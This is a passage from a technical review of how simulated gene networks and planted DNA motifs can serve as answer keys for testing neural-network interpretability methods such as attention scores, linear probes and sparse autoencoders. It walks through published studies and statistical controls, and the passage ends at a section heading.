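A simulated test is circular if its result follows from assumptions the researcher built into the generator. Kendiukhov (2026) gives an example and acknowledges the problem in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. Most of the paper examines trained networks, but one part tests interpretability methods on artificial data.

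The artificial gene networks contained about 15% of all possible links, and the simulated cells had realistic flaws such as missing readings and differences between batches. Kendiukhov then needed attention scores, which show how much a transformer draws on one gene when it processes another. Researchers often read high scores as signs of regulation. Instead of training a transformer and extracting its scores, he calculated artificial ones with this formula:

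attention = tanh(true network + structured noise + expression bias)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a link has a strength of 1 and the two noise terms add up to 0.2, its score is tanh(1.2), or 0.83. With the same noise, a pair of genes without a link scores tanh(0.2), or 0.20. The true links stand out because the formula takes their strength as an input.

Kendiukhov reports that three predictions held in these data:

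- Recovery of the gene network got worse with more cells, with the correlation between recovered and true links falling from 0.847 at 200 cells to 0.623 at 2,000.
- Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over many combinations of components, matched the true ranking of interactions with a correlation of 0.789. Testing each component alone reached 0.412.
- The theory's estimates of how much data is needed to detect a signal had a correlation of 0.887 with the simulated results.

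Kendiukhov acknowledges that the generator "encodes our theoretical assumptions by design", so the experiments confirm only that the framework is internally consistent. They are still useful for finding errors in the analysis code, and they show that the methods can recover links from scores that contain them. But because the experiments include no trained network, they do not test whether training puts the links into the scores.

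Another of Kendiukhov's simulations tests a method that scores links separately within each group of similar cells. The generator gave each group its own gene network, and the method received the correct group labels. With ten groups and 1,000 cells, the method scored 0.93 on a measure that combines missed and false links, versus 0.51 when all cells were pooled. Shuffling the labels removed the advantage, so the improvement depended on the correct grouping. But the simulation assumed that the groups differ and that the researcher knows which cells belong to each. On attention scores from Geneformer, the method's largest improvement in any layer was only 0.06, though this was on a different measure.

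A close match between the generator and a method can be useful if the researcher accounts for it. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues chose linear equations to suit two of the methods under test, GES and NOTEARS. If those methods then failed when the researchers introduced missing readings or hidden regulators, an unsuitable generator could not be the reason, so their failures are more informative than their successes on clean data.

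### Checks to run before training

These checks are recommendations, and they need only the generator's output and its answer key.

1. **Try trivial baselines.** Rank the genes by variance, average level, share of zero readings, R² and column number, then score each ranking exactly as you would score the neural network. The best of these scores is the minimum that the network has to beat. This matters with real data too: Kendiukhov found that a gene's variance alone predicted which genes respond to a perturbation better than Geneformer's attention did.

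2. **Run independence tests.** List the independences that the graph implies and test them on the exact values, before adding measurement noise. Use at least 20,000 cells, then check whether the results hold with more. Also check that each link in the answer key leaves a detectable trace, at least when its regulator is perturbed, since this will expose links that cancel out.

3. **Use a second generator.** Keep the same graph but change the equations. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues replaced their linear equations with curved ones, NOTEARS remained the best of the six methods at finding which genes are linked, while GES fell from second place to fourth. Changing the measurement process can matter even more. NOTEARS beat plain correlation by 0.99 to 0.81 on clean linear data, but both scored 0.53 when 80% of the readings were set to zero.

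4. **Get a generator from someone else.** People who design an interpretability tool tend to build the same assumptions into their simulations, and a second generator of their own may share them. The curved equations in the previous check kept the same noise and the same way of drawing graphs, for example. Ideally, somebody who did not work on the tool should write the generator and withhold the answer key until the tool's settings are final.

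## Ordering the systems from easy to hard and training on them

Once a generator has passed these checks, the researcher can use it to make a series of artificial systems, each harder than the last. If a neural network learns the mechanism of one system but fails on the next, and only one thing changed between them, that change is the likely cause. A researcher who jumps from 25 genes with clean readings to 100 genes with feedback loops and mostly missing readings won't know which change caused a failure.

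### What makes a system harder

Artificial gene networks can be made harder in at least nine ways. Changing even one setting can have side effects, which the table lists.

| Dimension | How to make it harder | Side effect to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Add genes | Each gene may also gain regulators |
| Density | Add links | Guessing becomes more successful |
| Combined regulation | Require two regulators at once instead of adding their effects | Target genes become less active |
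| Feedback | Add loops | The system may never settle |
| Hidden regulators | Delete a gene's readings | Some links may stop being identifiable |
| Redundancy | Give a gene interchangeable regulators | Single-gene perturbations stop revealing the links |
| Mixed cell types | Pool cells that have different gene networks | Fewer cells come from each network |
| Measurement noise | Hide more readings | Weakly active genes almost vanish from the data |
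| Changed rules | Alter link strengths, or rewire some links between contexts | Each context needs its own answer key |

Making a network larger can easily change a second dimension too, the number of regulators per gene. If 10% of all pairs of genes are linked, a network of 25 genes has 30 links, or 1.2 regulators per gene, while a network of 100 genes has 495 links, or about five per gene. To change only the size, the researcher would have to lower the percentage to about 2.4% in the larger network.

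### Turning one dial at a time

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues designed their linear generator for this kind of test. They raised each of its seven settings through five levels while leaving the others at easy values, and repeated each level ten times with new random draws. By default, the generator produced 800 cells with 25 genes, and 10% of gene pairs were linked.

They tested six methods of recovering the links from unperturbed cells:

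- Plain correlation and mutual information score each pair of genes separately.
- GENIE3 predicts each gene from all the others with a large set of decision trees.
- PC removes a link if the two genes become independent once other genes are known.
- The simplified GES adds regulators to a gene for as long as they improve the fit enough.
- NOTEARS fits all the link strengths at once and forbids loops.

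The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and here it ignores the direction of links. It penalizes both missed and false links, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing scores roughly the share of pairs that have a link, which is 0.10 by default. On clean data, the other four methods scored from 0.81 (correlation) to 0.99 (NOTEARS). The table shows how much each score changed between the easiest and hardest settings.

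| Difficulty | Correlation | Mutual information | GENIE3 | PC | GES | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing readings (0 to 80%) | −0.28 | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.43 | −0.46 |
| Hidden factors (0 to 16) | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Cells from a second gene network (0 to 50%) | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.37 | −0.42 | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| Links with feedback (0 to 50%) | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
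| Pairs of genes with a link (5% to 30%) | −0.41 | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Link strengths that drift over time | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The seventh setting was the number of cells. Raising it from 200 to 3,200 improved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.07, so a shortage of data was not the main problem.

Missing readings lowered the scores of mutual information and GENIE3 the most. Mutual information ended at about 0.12, close to guessing. It sorts each gene's readings into six equally full bins, which is impossible when most of the readings are zero. The other four methods all ended between 0.51 and 0.53.

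Hidden factors, each affecting about 30% of the genes, lowered the scores of all six methods to between 0.59 and 0.70, which is unsurprising without perturbation data. NOTEARS still scored well when feedback was added, although its score counts only the original links.

Methods with similar scores can also make different mistakes. With feedback on half the links, about 23% of the top predictions from correlation were correct and another 23% had the direction reversed. In the densest gene networks, about 62% of the predictions from GES connected genes that had a common ancestor but no direct link. A researcher should record the type of each error along with the total.

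Real data combine several difficulties, so Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested 64 combinations of missing readings, hidden factors and density. The combined damage was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which they attribute to shared causes of failure. But some of this difference is due to the scoring, because guessing scores higher in denser networks. With 80% of the readings hidden, mutual information scored about 0.07 in the sparsest gene networks, where guessing scores about 0.05. When the networks were also dense and had 16 hidden factors, it scored about 0.30, the same as guessing. The score for guessing therefore needs to be recalculated at each level of difficulty.

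The combinations also changed which method performed best. With at least 60% of readings missing, correlation did best in sparse gene networks and GES did best in the densest ones. An easy-to-hard ordering should therefore start with single changes and end with a few combinations. None of the six methods is a neural network, so these results can't be used to predict which difficulty would make a neural network fail.

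### Planting motifs in random DNA

Researchers have trained neural networks on systems ordered from easy to hard using regulatory DNA, which controls when genes are active. A transcription factor attaches to DNA at short sequences that resemble a preferred pattern, its motif. Biologists write a motif as a table that gives the probability of each DNA letter (A, C, G or T) at each position. If a motif has eight positions, each with a 90% chance of having the preferred letter, only 43% of the sequences drawn from the table will have all eight.

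The generator makes an artificial example by drawing a random background sequence and a version of the motif, then writing the motif over part of the background. The researcher chooses the rule that determines the label, such as "active in heart cells", and this rule is the true mechanism. The generator also saves the position of every planted site.

Random DNA also contains motifs by accident. A particular sequence of six letters will appear about 0.7 times on average in 3,000 random letters, and the answer key won't include these accidental copies. The researcher can search for and remove them. *inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can mask such sites. The program also controls the positions and spacing of planted motifs and how often they occur together, and can plant them in real DNA instead of random letters.

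Six example datasets from Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022), in *seqgra*, form a ready-made ladder. In each, the neural network has to identify which of four cell types a sequence belongs to, based on:

1. a fixed sequence of letters at the centre
2. a motif at the centre, whose letters can vary
3. a motif at a random position
4. a combination of motifs, none of which is specific to one cell type
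5. the order of the motifs
6. the spacing between the motifs

The order of difficulty depends partly on the neural network. Krismer and colleagues found that networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters did better when single motifs determined the label, while networks with millions did better when the order or spacing of motifs determined it. Researchers should therefore test the order of difficulty on the kind of network they are studying.

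### The two-motif task

The simplest widely used task that requires combining motifs comes from Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. They generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. A third contained the motif of the transcription factor ELF1, a third contained that of SIX5, and a third contained both and were the only ones labeled positive. They also planted two other motifs at random as decoys.

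A network with just two layers classified every held-out sequence correctly. The task is easy partly because Greenside and colleagues always planted the strongest-binding version of ELF1 and SIX5, so the network only had to recognise fixed sequences. However, they planted one or two copies of each motif, so a sequence with two sites could be positive or negative, and the network could not classify sequences by counting sites alone.

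In *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* (2021), Ullah and Ben-Hur repeated the task with 120,000 sequences and a network that used attention. The network also achieved perfect accuracy, and all the significant interactions they extracted from it involved ELF1 and SIX5.

Both datasets omit sequences that contain neither motif, so the labels fit "positive if both motifs are present" and "positive if both are present or both are absent" equally well. A network could have learned either rule and still scored 100%. Adding a fourth group with neither motif would distinguish between the two rules.

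### Twelve grammars

Chen and Capra (2020), in *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, took planted motifs much further. They used the real motifs of 26 transcription factors to build artificial enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes, often from a distance. A grammar is a rule about which motifs occur together and how they are arranged. They wrote 12 grammars of three kinds:

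- Five were clusters of three to five copies of one motif within 120 letters.
- Five were clusters of four different motifs, in any order, within 120 letters.
- Two were "enhanceosomes", in which four motifs have a fixed order and spacing.

They then defined 12 classes of enhancer, each with two grammars. A grammar could belong to two classes, so recognising one grammar was not always enough to identify the class. To make each of the 30,000 sequences, they planted two to four copies of each of its grammars in 3,000 random letters.

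The neural network was a ResNet, in which some connections skip over layers to make deep networks easier to train. A simpler network with three convolutional layers did not perform well enough on these tasks.

Chen and Capra compared three options for the network's negative examples, meaning sequences that are not enhancers: using none, scrambling the enhancers while preserving how often each short string of letters occurred, or moving the planted sites to random positions. The third option keeps every motif but breaks up the grammars, so a network can't succeed by recognising motifs alone.

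#### The first scenario

In the first scenario, the network had to classify each sequence, with the moved-site sequences as negatives. Its average auROC (the chance of ranking a random member of a class above a random non-member) was 0.999, and its average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.982.

Chen and Capra then looked for the grammars in the network's second-to-last layer, which has 32 units. For each planted site, they calculated 32 attribution scores, one for how much the site's letters contributed to each unit's activity. They sorted the sites into 12 groups by the similarity of their scores and named each group after its most common grammar. This labeled 85.1% of the sites correctly. In an early layer, sites from the same grammar did not group together.

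This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the sorting procedure was given the true number of grammars and the position of every site. The network recovered clusters of a single motif best, finding more than 97% of their sites. But the sites in such a cluster look alike, so a network that had learned only the motif could produce a similar grouping. Clusters that contain different motifs are better evidence that the network learned combinations.

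#### Choosing the negatives

Researchers can't move the planted sites this way in real DNA, because nobody knows all the true sites. Chen and Capra therefore trained other networks with no negatives or with scrambled sequences, and tested them on the moved-site sequences. Scrambling that preserved strings of eight letters worked almost as well as moving the sites, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.957 and 85.3% of the sites assigned to the right grammar.

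Networks trained with no negatives, or with negatives scrambled to preserve only shorter strings, often mistook the moved-site sequences for enhancers. Many motifs are longer than six letters, so this scrambling destroys them, and a network can reject the negatives just because they lack motifs. Preserving strings of 12 letters reduced the precision-recall score to 0.506, probably because it left the negatives too similar to the enhancers.

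#### Mixed categories and stray sites

In the second scenario, Chen and Capra pooled the 12 classes into five overlapping categories, much as a tissue sample pools several cell types. The network still assigned 89.2% of the sites to the right grammar, slightly more than in the supposedly easier first scenario. With only one figure for each scenario, the difference could be due to chance.

In the third scenario, 80% of the sites were strays that belonged to no grammar. Their profiles overlapped with those of the grammar sites, so sorting the profiles no longer separated the grammars. Chen and Capra then kept only the 10% of sites with the highest total attribution, which removed 97.7% of the stray sites and 59.3% of the grammar sites. Of every 1,000 sites, about 81 grammar sites and 18 stray ones remained, enough to reconstruct 11 of the 12 grammars. The network apparently didn't need the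 last grammar, an enhanceosome, because it could identify the relevant sequences by elimination.

#### Accurate predictions without the grammars

To test this explanation, Chen and Capra made some of the grammars redundant. They defined three categories with no grammars in common. In the first category, half of the sequence types contained grammars A and B (names simplified here), and the other half contained C and D. Recognising either A or B was enough to classify the first half, and recognising either C or D was enough for the second.

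The network's predictions were nearly perfect, with an auROC of 0.995. But it appeared to have learned only sites A and C, and its representations of them were indistinguishable. Training did not require it to separate them, because both led to the same answer.

This is the study's clearest case of a network predicting accurately without learning the mechanism, and it was caused by the choice of categories rather than by noise or a shortage of data. An answer key for such a system should not require the network to represent all four grammars. To test whether the network can learn all four, the researcher needs categories that force it to distinguish them, as the overlapping classes did in the first scenario.

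Chen and Capra also trained a network on real mouse enhancers from 12 tissues. It predicted only moderately well, with auROCs between 0.71 and 0.81. One group of sites included most of the sites for three transcription factors known to work together in the heart, but these three factors had only 13 sites in total.

### Results with newer networks

Later work suggests that changing the architecture alone doesn't solve these problems. Krismer and colleagues compared three large networks designed for DNA, training each from scratch on planted motifs. DeepSEA, an older design, had the highest accuracy on every dataset. In a separate test of small networks, all the versions approached perfect scores with enough data, but some needed up to 100,000 more examples than others. A network that fails with one amount of data may therefore only need more.

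*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field, including transformers. It concludes that comparisons between architectures rarely have a clear winner, and that well-tuned convolutional networks sometimes match transformers. It also warns that attributions can be unstable even when a network predicts held-out data well.

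In August 2026, Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (*BaGGLS*) trained five small networks to detect a motif made of two parts with a fixed order and spacing. The networks' average auROC was 0.91. The researchers then used a statistical method to rank 1,500 possible effects, both single motifs and pairs, by their importance in the networks' attributions. The true pair was among the top 20 in 82.7% of 225 tests, compared with about 1% for a random ranking. They note that their method can't find an interaction that the network missed, so the failures could be due to either the network or the ranking method.

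None of these studies repeated the test with redundant grammars, so they don't show whether a newer network would learn all of them. There is little reason to expect this, because training still wouldn't reward learning them all.

### A fresh network or one trained onward

The researcher must also decide whether to train a new neural network on each rung. Chen and Capra trained a separate network for each scenario, and this is the best default for a test. Each network starts from random weights and trains on only one rung's data, so earlier training cannot explain its failures.

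The alternative is to train one network on the first rung and then continue with the second, to see whether it reuses what it has learned. For example, a network that already recognises single motifs might learn combinations from fewer examples than a fresh network would. Retesting the network on the first rung also shows whether it has forgotten anything. Because this network has also trained on the first rung's examples, the researcher should compare it with a fresh network trained on the same total number of examples. Pretraining one network on many simulated systems at once is meant to prepare it for real data.

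Training the same network on each system in turn, from easy to hard, gives it a curriculum, an order of examples intended to improve learning. If the ordering is used only for testing, it just has to show where networks fail, which it can do even if the order has no effect on learning. None of the DNA studies described here compared an easy-to-hard order with a random one, so they provide no evidence that a curriculum helps a network learn the mechanism. Sethi and Zhou's protein network learned simple effects before complex ones without any such ordering, so a curriculum may add little to ordinary training.

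A fair test would train three groups of networks on the same examples for the same number of steps, but in different orders: easy to hard, hard to easy, and random. The researcher should compare how well the networks' internals match the true mechanism, since a curriculum could help networks learn to predict sooner without improving that match.

### Seeds, checkpoints and pass marks

The other training choices below are recommendations, though some of the studies above followed parts of them.

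**The researcher should use several seeds.** A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. The generator's seed affects the artificial data, and the network's seed affects its starting weights, so the researcher should vary them separately. Krismer and colleagues used five seeds for their simulations. They found that a seed of zero made training unstable for some combinations of rules and networks, in two software libraries. Five networks are a sensible minimum. If training produced a match only half the time, all five would match by luck in about 3% of cases. With redundant grammars, the researcher could also use several seeds to see whether every network learns the same one.

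**Saving checkpoints.** Checkpoints are copies of the network saved partway through training. Comparing them shows whether the match with the mechanism appears when predictions improve or only later, and can show whether further training destroys the match. The network usually changes fastest at the start, so the early checkpoints should be closer together.

The researcher should set a minimum prediction score before looking inside any network, because failing to find the mechanism in a network that can't do the task doesn't test the interpretability tool. The test set should include examples on which the likely shortcut fails. Chen and Capra's moved-site sequences were such examples, and they exposed networks that had learned motifs but not grammars. Every network above the minimum should go on to the next stage, because the one that predicts best may not represent the mechanism best, as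 with the orbit transformers. The researcher should also report how many networks scored below the minimum.

**Fixing the analysis in advance.** An analysis like Chen and Capra's involves choosing a layer, an attribution method, a number of groups and a cutoff for weak sites. Ten layers and five cutoffs alone allow 50 analyses. If each has a 5% chance of a false match, two or three will produce one on average. With simulated systems, the researcher can easily guard against this by making all these choices on a few practice systems, writing them down, and then applying them unchanged to systems generated with new seeds.

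## Reading the representation with probes and sparse autoencoders

A generator saves the value of every hidden variable in every simulated cell, so a researcher can check whether a trained neural network's representation contains those values. A linear probe tests for one chosen variable at a time. A sparse autoencoder splits the representation into features without being given a list of variables, and the researcher then checks which features match true variables.

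### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the activities in one layer of the network:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activities of the layer's units, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, runs simulated cells through it and records the activities. The researcher then fits the probe by minimizing squared error on some of the cells and scores it on the rest. The usual score is R², which is 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average and negative for worse ones. If the data only partly reveal the variable, the probe's target should be an ideal observer's belief about it, as in the earlier example of open and closed DNA.

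The probe should be simple, like the translation in a causal abstraction, because a powerful one could do the calculation itself. Even a simple probe's success shows only that the information is present in the neural network. Showing that the network uses the information requires intervening on the network.

### Controls for a probe

The first control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design, because random weights can preserve a lot of information. If a layer computes 500 randomly weighted sums of 128 gene readings, a linear probe can recover every reading exactly, even though the network has learned nothing.

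Shuffling the variable's values among the cells shows how well the probe can fit noise. With 150 units and 200 cells, a probe fitted to shuffled values reaches an R² of about 0.75 on the cells used to fit it. With 10,000 cells, this drops to about 0.015. On new cells, the probe fitted to 200 cells does far worse than guessing the average, with an R² of about −3, while the one fitted to 10,000 scores just below zero.

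Shuffling values among cells is too easy a test when the variable has one value per cell type. If the representation clearly separates 40 types, for example, a probe can assign any value to each type, so it could fit 40 made-up values as well as the true ones, even on new cells of the same types. The researcher should instead shuffle the values among types, and also test the probe on types left out of the fitting.

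The last control is a probe on the raw input. A layer cannot contain more information about a hidden variable than the network's input does, but training can make that information easier to read. For example, suppose a hidden variable is on when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half the cells, independently of the other. A linear probe on the two readings would have an R² of 0. If a linear probe on the representation scores 0.9, and one on the untrained network scores much less, training has made the variable easier to read linearly. If, for another variable, a probe on the raw input also scores 0.9, the representation's score is not evidence that training did this.

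### Superposition

Researchers can only probe for variables they have thought of. Inspecting single units is a poor way to find others, because a network can represent more variables than it has units. In this arrangement, called superposition, each variable corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many units, and the directions overlap.

Two units can represent three variables if the variables' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first variable is active, at strength 1, the activity is 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. Treating negative values as zero gives the correct strengths. But when the first two variables are both active at full strength, the activity along each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for variables that are rarely active together.

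### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the representation x as a much longer list of feature activities z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the representation from that list. Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original x and the rebuilt x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. With λ at 0.1, a description that uses one feature with an activity of 2 and leaves an error of 0.05 has a loss of 0.25. A description with three features whose activities add up to 4 might reduce the error to 0.01, but its loss is 0.41, so training favours the shorter description. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest features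 in each cell.

Finding many features isn't evidence that they are real variables. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* reports more than 107,000 features across all the layers of Geneformer and scGPT. It says 99.8% of them are invisible to standard linear methods such as singular value decomposition (SVD), and interprets this as a sign of massive superposition. But SVD can't produce more components than a layer has dimensions. Geneformer's layers have 1,152 dimensions, and the analysis found an average of about 4,600 features in each. If each component can match only one feature, about three-quarters of the features had to go unmatched, whatever the network had learned. Real cells don't come with a known set of true variables to check against, so there is no direct way to tell how many of the features are real.

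### Schuster's simulated cells

Artificial cells do come with an answer key. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated cells with 20,000 genes, 100 hidden regulators and 40 cell types, using 90,000 cells for training and 10,000 for validation. The generator has four steps:

1. It draws an original level for each regulator. The average rises steadily from 1.1 for the first regulator to 110 for the hundredth.
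2. It adds a batch shift that depends on which of three batches the cell belongs to, imitating technical differences between experiments.
3. It applies the cell type's switches. Each regulator is on in about 30% of the types, and where it is off, its final level is zero.
4. It calculates each gene's reading by adding up the final levels of the regulators linked to it. Each regulator controls a random 10% of the genes, or about 2,000.

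This is simpler than the gene networks in earlier sections, with no repression, no links among the regulators and no measurement noise.

Schuster trained autoencoders of many sizes to compress the 20,000 readings into between 20 and 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them. Schuster then fitted linear regressions, in effect probes, to test how well each hidden variable could be read from the compressed numbers. Schuster also trained sparse autoencoders of four sizes on one of the better autoencoders, which had 150 compressed numbers, and looked for the feature that correlated most strongly with each variable. The table compares these methods with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions that vary as independently as possible. A negative correlation is as informative as a positive one of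 the same size.

| Hidden variable | Rank in the regressions | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Cell-type switches | 2 | −0.54 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Batch shift | 3 | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Level after the batch shift | 4 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Original level | 5 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

#### Why some variables were easier to recover

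Distance from the gene readings explains only part of this order. The switches and the shifted levels are equally far from the readings, yet the regressions recovered the switches better. Schuster concludes that a variable's type and its role in the generator also matter.

The generator's equations suggest a more specific reason. In an average cell type, 70 of the 100 regulators are switched off, and the gene readings contain no information about their levels before that. Even an ideal observer could recover only the other 30 levels and would have to guess the average for the rest, which gives an R² of about 0.3. A low score for the original or shifted levels therefore doesn't show that the autoencoders failed.

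The high score for the final levels is also less impressive than it looks. For the 50th regulator, being on or off accounts for more than 97% of the variation in its final level, so a representation that merely distinguished the 40 cell types would score very well on it. Because every reading is a sum of final levels, the readings give 20,000 equations with 100 unknowns, and a linear probe on the raw input could recover the final levels exactly. The study includes none of the three controls described above, so it doesn't show how much training contributed.

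#### Lower error, worse recovery

Deeper and wider autoencoders reconstructed the readings more accurately but tended to recover the more distant variables less well. Schuster doesn't test an explanation for this pattern. One possibility is that reconstruction requires only the final levels, so training doesn't push the network to represent the original levels and the batch shift separately. Another is that larger networks encode the information nonlinearly, so a linear regression can't recover it. Fitting a nonlinear probe would help distinguish these explanations. If it recovered the variables, the information would still be present in a different form.

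#### What the sparse autoencoder added

Schuster reports that a large sparse autoencoder recovered the final levels nearly perfectly, although the average over the four sizes was 0.74. No individual feature represented an original level. Schuster found that sparse autoencoders had no significant advantage over the simpler methods for recovering known variables, though the table suggests one for the cell-type switches.

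Schuster then used a sparse autoencoder with 15,000 features, of which 11,849 were ever active, to test whether the features revealed which genes each regulator controls. Schuster linked a gene to a feature if their similarity passed a threshold, then compared each feature's linked genes with the true genes of each of the 100 regulators. On average, the best-matching feature included between 75% and 95% of a regulator's true genes, depending on the threshold.

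Coverage ignores false links, however, so a feature linked to every gene would score 100%. The thresholds ranged from the 20th to the 70th percentile of all similarities. If genes above the threshold count as linked, even the strictest threshold links the average feature to 6,000 genes. A regulator controls only about 2,000, so at least two-thirds of the average feature's links would be false. The result shows the features contain some information about the wiring, but a usable reconstruction would need to be much more precise.

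### SynthSAEBench

If a sparse autoencoder misses a variable, the network may not have represented it, or the autoencoder may have failed to find it. A probe helps to tell these cases apart, because if it can read the variable, the representation must contain it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the doubt by generating representations directly instead of taking them from a trained network, so it is known which variables they contain.

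Their data imitate the internal activations of a language model rather than biological data, with 16,384 true features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, which overlaps with its closest neighbour's by 0.15 on average, where 1 would mean the same direction. Individual features are active in anywhere from 0.05% to 40% of samples, and a typical sample has about 34 active features. Most features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not. Cell types form a tree with much the same structure, since a B cell must be a blood cell and can't also be a T cell. To make each sample, the program multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

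Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 200 million samples each. They used F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, to score how closely the samples where each learned feature was active matched those of its closest true feature. For example, if a feature is active in 100 cells, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 where it should be active, its precision is 0.8 (80/100), its recall is 0.5 (80/160) and its F1 is 0.62.

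The best type of sparse autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the sparse autoencoders had no labels and only 4,096 features to describe 16,384 variables. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect a real network to contain more variables than any sparse autoencoder has features.

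The benchmark exposed several failures:

- **Reconstruction was a poor guide to quality.** The type with the best F1, called Matryoshka, reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit, which picks its features one after another, reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features badly.
- **Overlap could improve the wrong score.** When the directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match with the true features got worse.
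- **Allowing more active features traded one error for another.** The sparse autoencoders missed fewer true features but raised more false alarms.
- **Stronger correlations had a similar effect.** They improved reconstruction for most types but slightly reduced F1.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed the size mismatch by giving each sparse autoencoder as many features as there were true ones, 3,200 in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none.

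Schuster found TopK the least satisfactory of three types of sparse autoencoder in a small simulation with five genes, so no type is best for all data. A researcher studying gene networks should choose a type by testing on practice systems, and shouldn't expect it to find regulators that are active in only a few cells.

As a null comparison, Korznikov and colleagues also trained restricted sparse autoencoders on language models, either fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values or letting its feature directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. With artificial cells, the researcher can score restricted versions directly against the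 true variables. The researcher should also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on an untrained network.

### Matching features to true variables

In SynthSAEBench, every true feature has a known direction that can be compared with the learned ones. A neural network trained on artificial cells learns its own directions, so there are no known ones to compare against. The researcher instead has to look for features whose activity rises and falls with a true variable from cell to cell.

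#### The best match by chance

Searching many features will always turn up a correlation. If 15,000 features and a hidden variable are all unrelated, a rough formula for the best correlation, ignoring its sign, is:

√(2 × ln(2 × number of features) / number of cells)

This gives about 0.45 for 100 cells and just under 0.05 for 10,000, both slightly too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution for overlaps between random directions. It also applies to correlations, and it puts the typical best match at about 0.40 and 0.04. Searching for 100 variables instead of one raises the highest chance correlation over 100 cells to about 0.48. A match of 0.45 would therefore be uninformative with 100 cells but far above chance with 10,000.

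These formulas assume bell-shaped values, and rare features can produce higher chance correlations than they predict. If a feature and a variable are each active in only three cells, sharing one of them by luck gives a correlation of about 0.33, however many cells there are in total. A safer method is to shuffle the variable's values among the cells, repeat the entire search and record the best match, and to do this several hundred times. Shuffling within each cell type is stricter, because it removes matches that arise only because the feature and the variable both follow cell type. Schuster's final levels would need this stricter shuffle.

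#### One-to-one matching and new cells

Letting every variable choose its favourite feature can credit the same feature many times. Consider these correlations:

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Feature 1 is the best match for both regulators, which gives an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching uses each feature at most once and selects the pairing with the highest total. Here it pairs feature 1 with B and feature 2 with A, which lowers the average to 0.75. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the best pairing for thousands of features.

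*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for SynthSAEBench. The first pairs learned and true directions one to one. The second matches each learned feature to the true feature whose activity correlates most strongly with its own, so several learned features can share the same match. A researcher should report both kinds of score, because a large gap between them suggests duplicated or mixed features.

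The researcher should choose the pairs on one set of cells and score them on another. A correlation of 0.40 that arises by chance in 100 cells will usually fall to within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero in another 100, while the correlation for a real match will stay roughly the same.

#### Features that split or merge

One-to-one matching can be too strict when several features share a variable. For example, one feature might track a regulator in B cells and another in T cells. Each would correlate only moderately with the regulator, though together they describe it fully. To detect this, the researcher can fit probes limited to one feature, then two, then five. If the score jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 when the second feature is added, the variable is split across two features.

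The sparsity penalty can also cause features to merge. Suppose two regulators are always active together, each with a strength of 1, and the network represents them in perpendicular directions. If every feature's direction has a length of 1, two separate features will have a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing between them needs an activity of only 1.41 and reconstructs the representation just as well, so training will favour it. The researcher can find merged features by predicting each feature from the true variables and counting how many variables the prediction needs. Adding cells in which only one regulator is active would make the sparse autoencoder more likely to separate them.

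### Comparing matches across rungs

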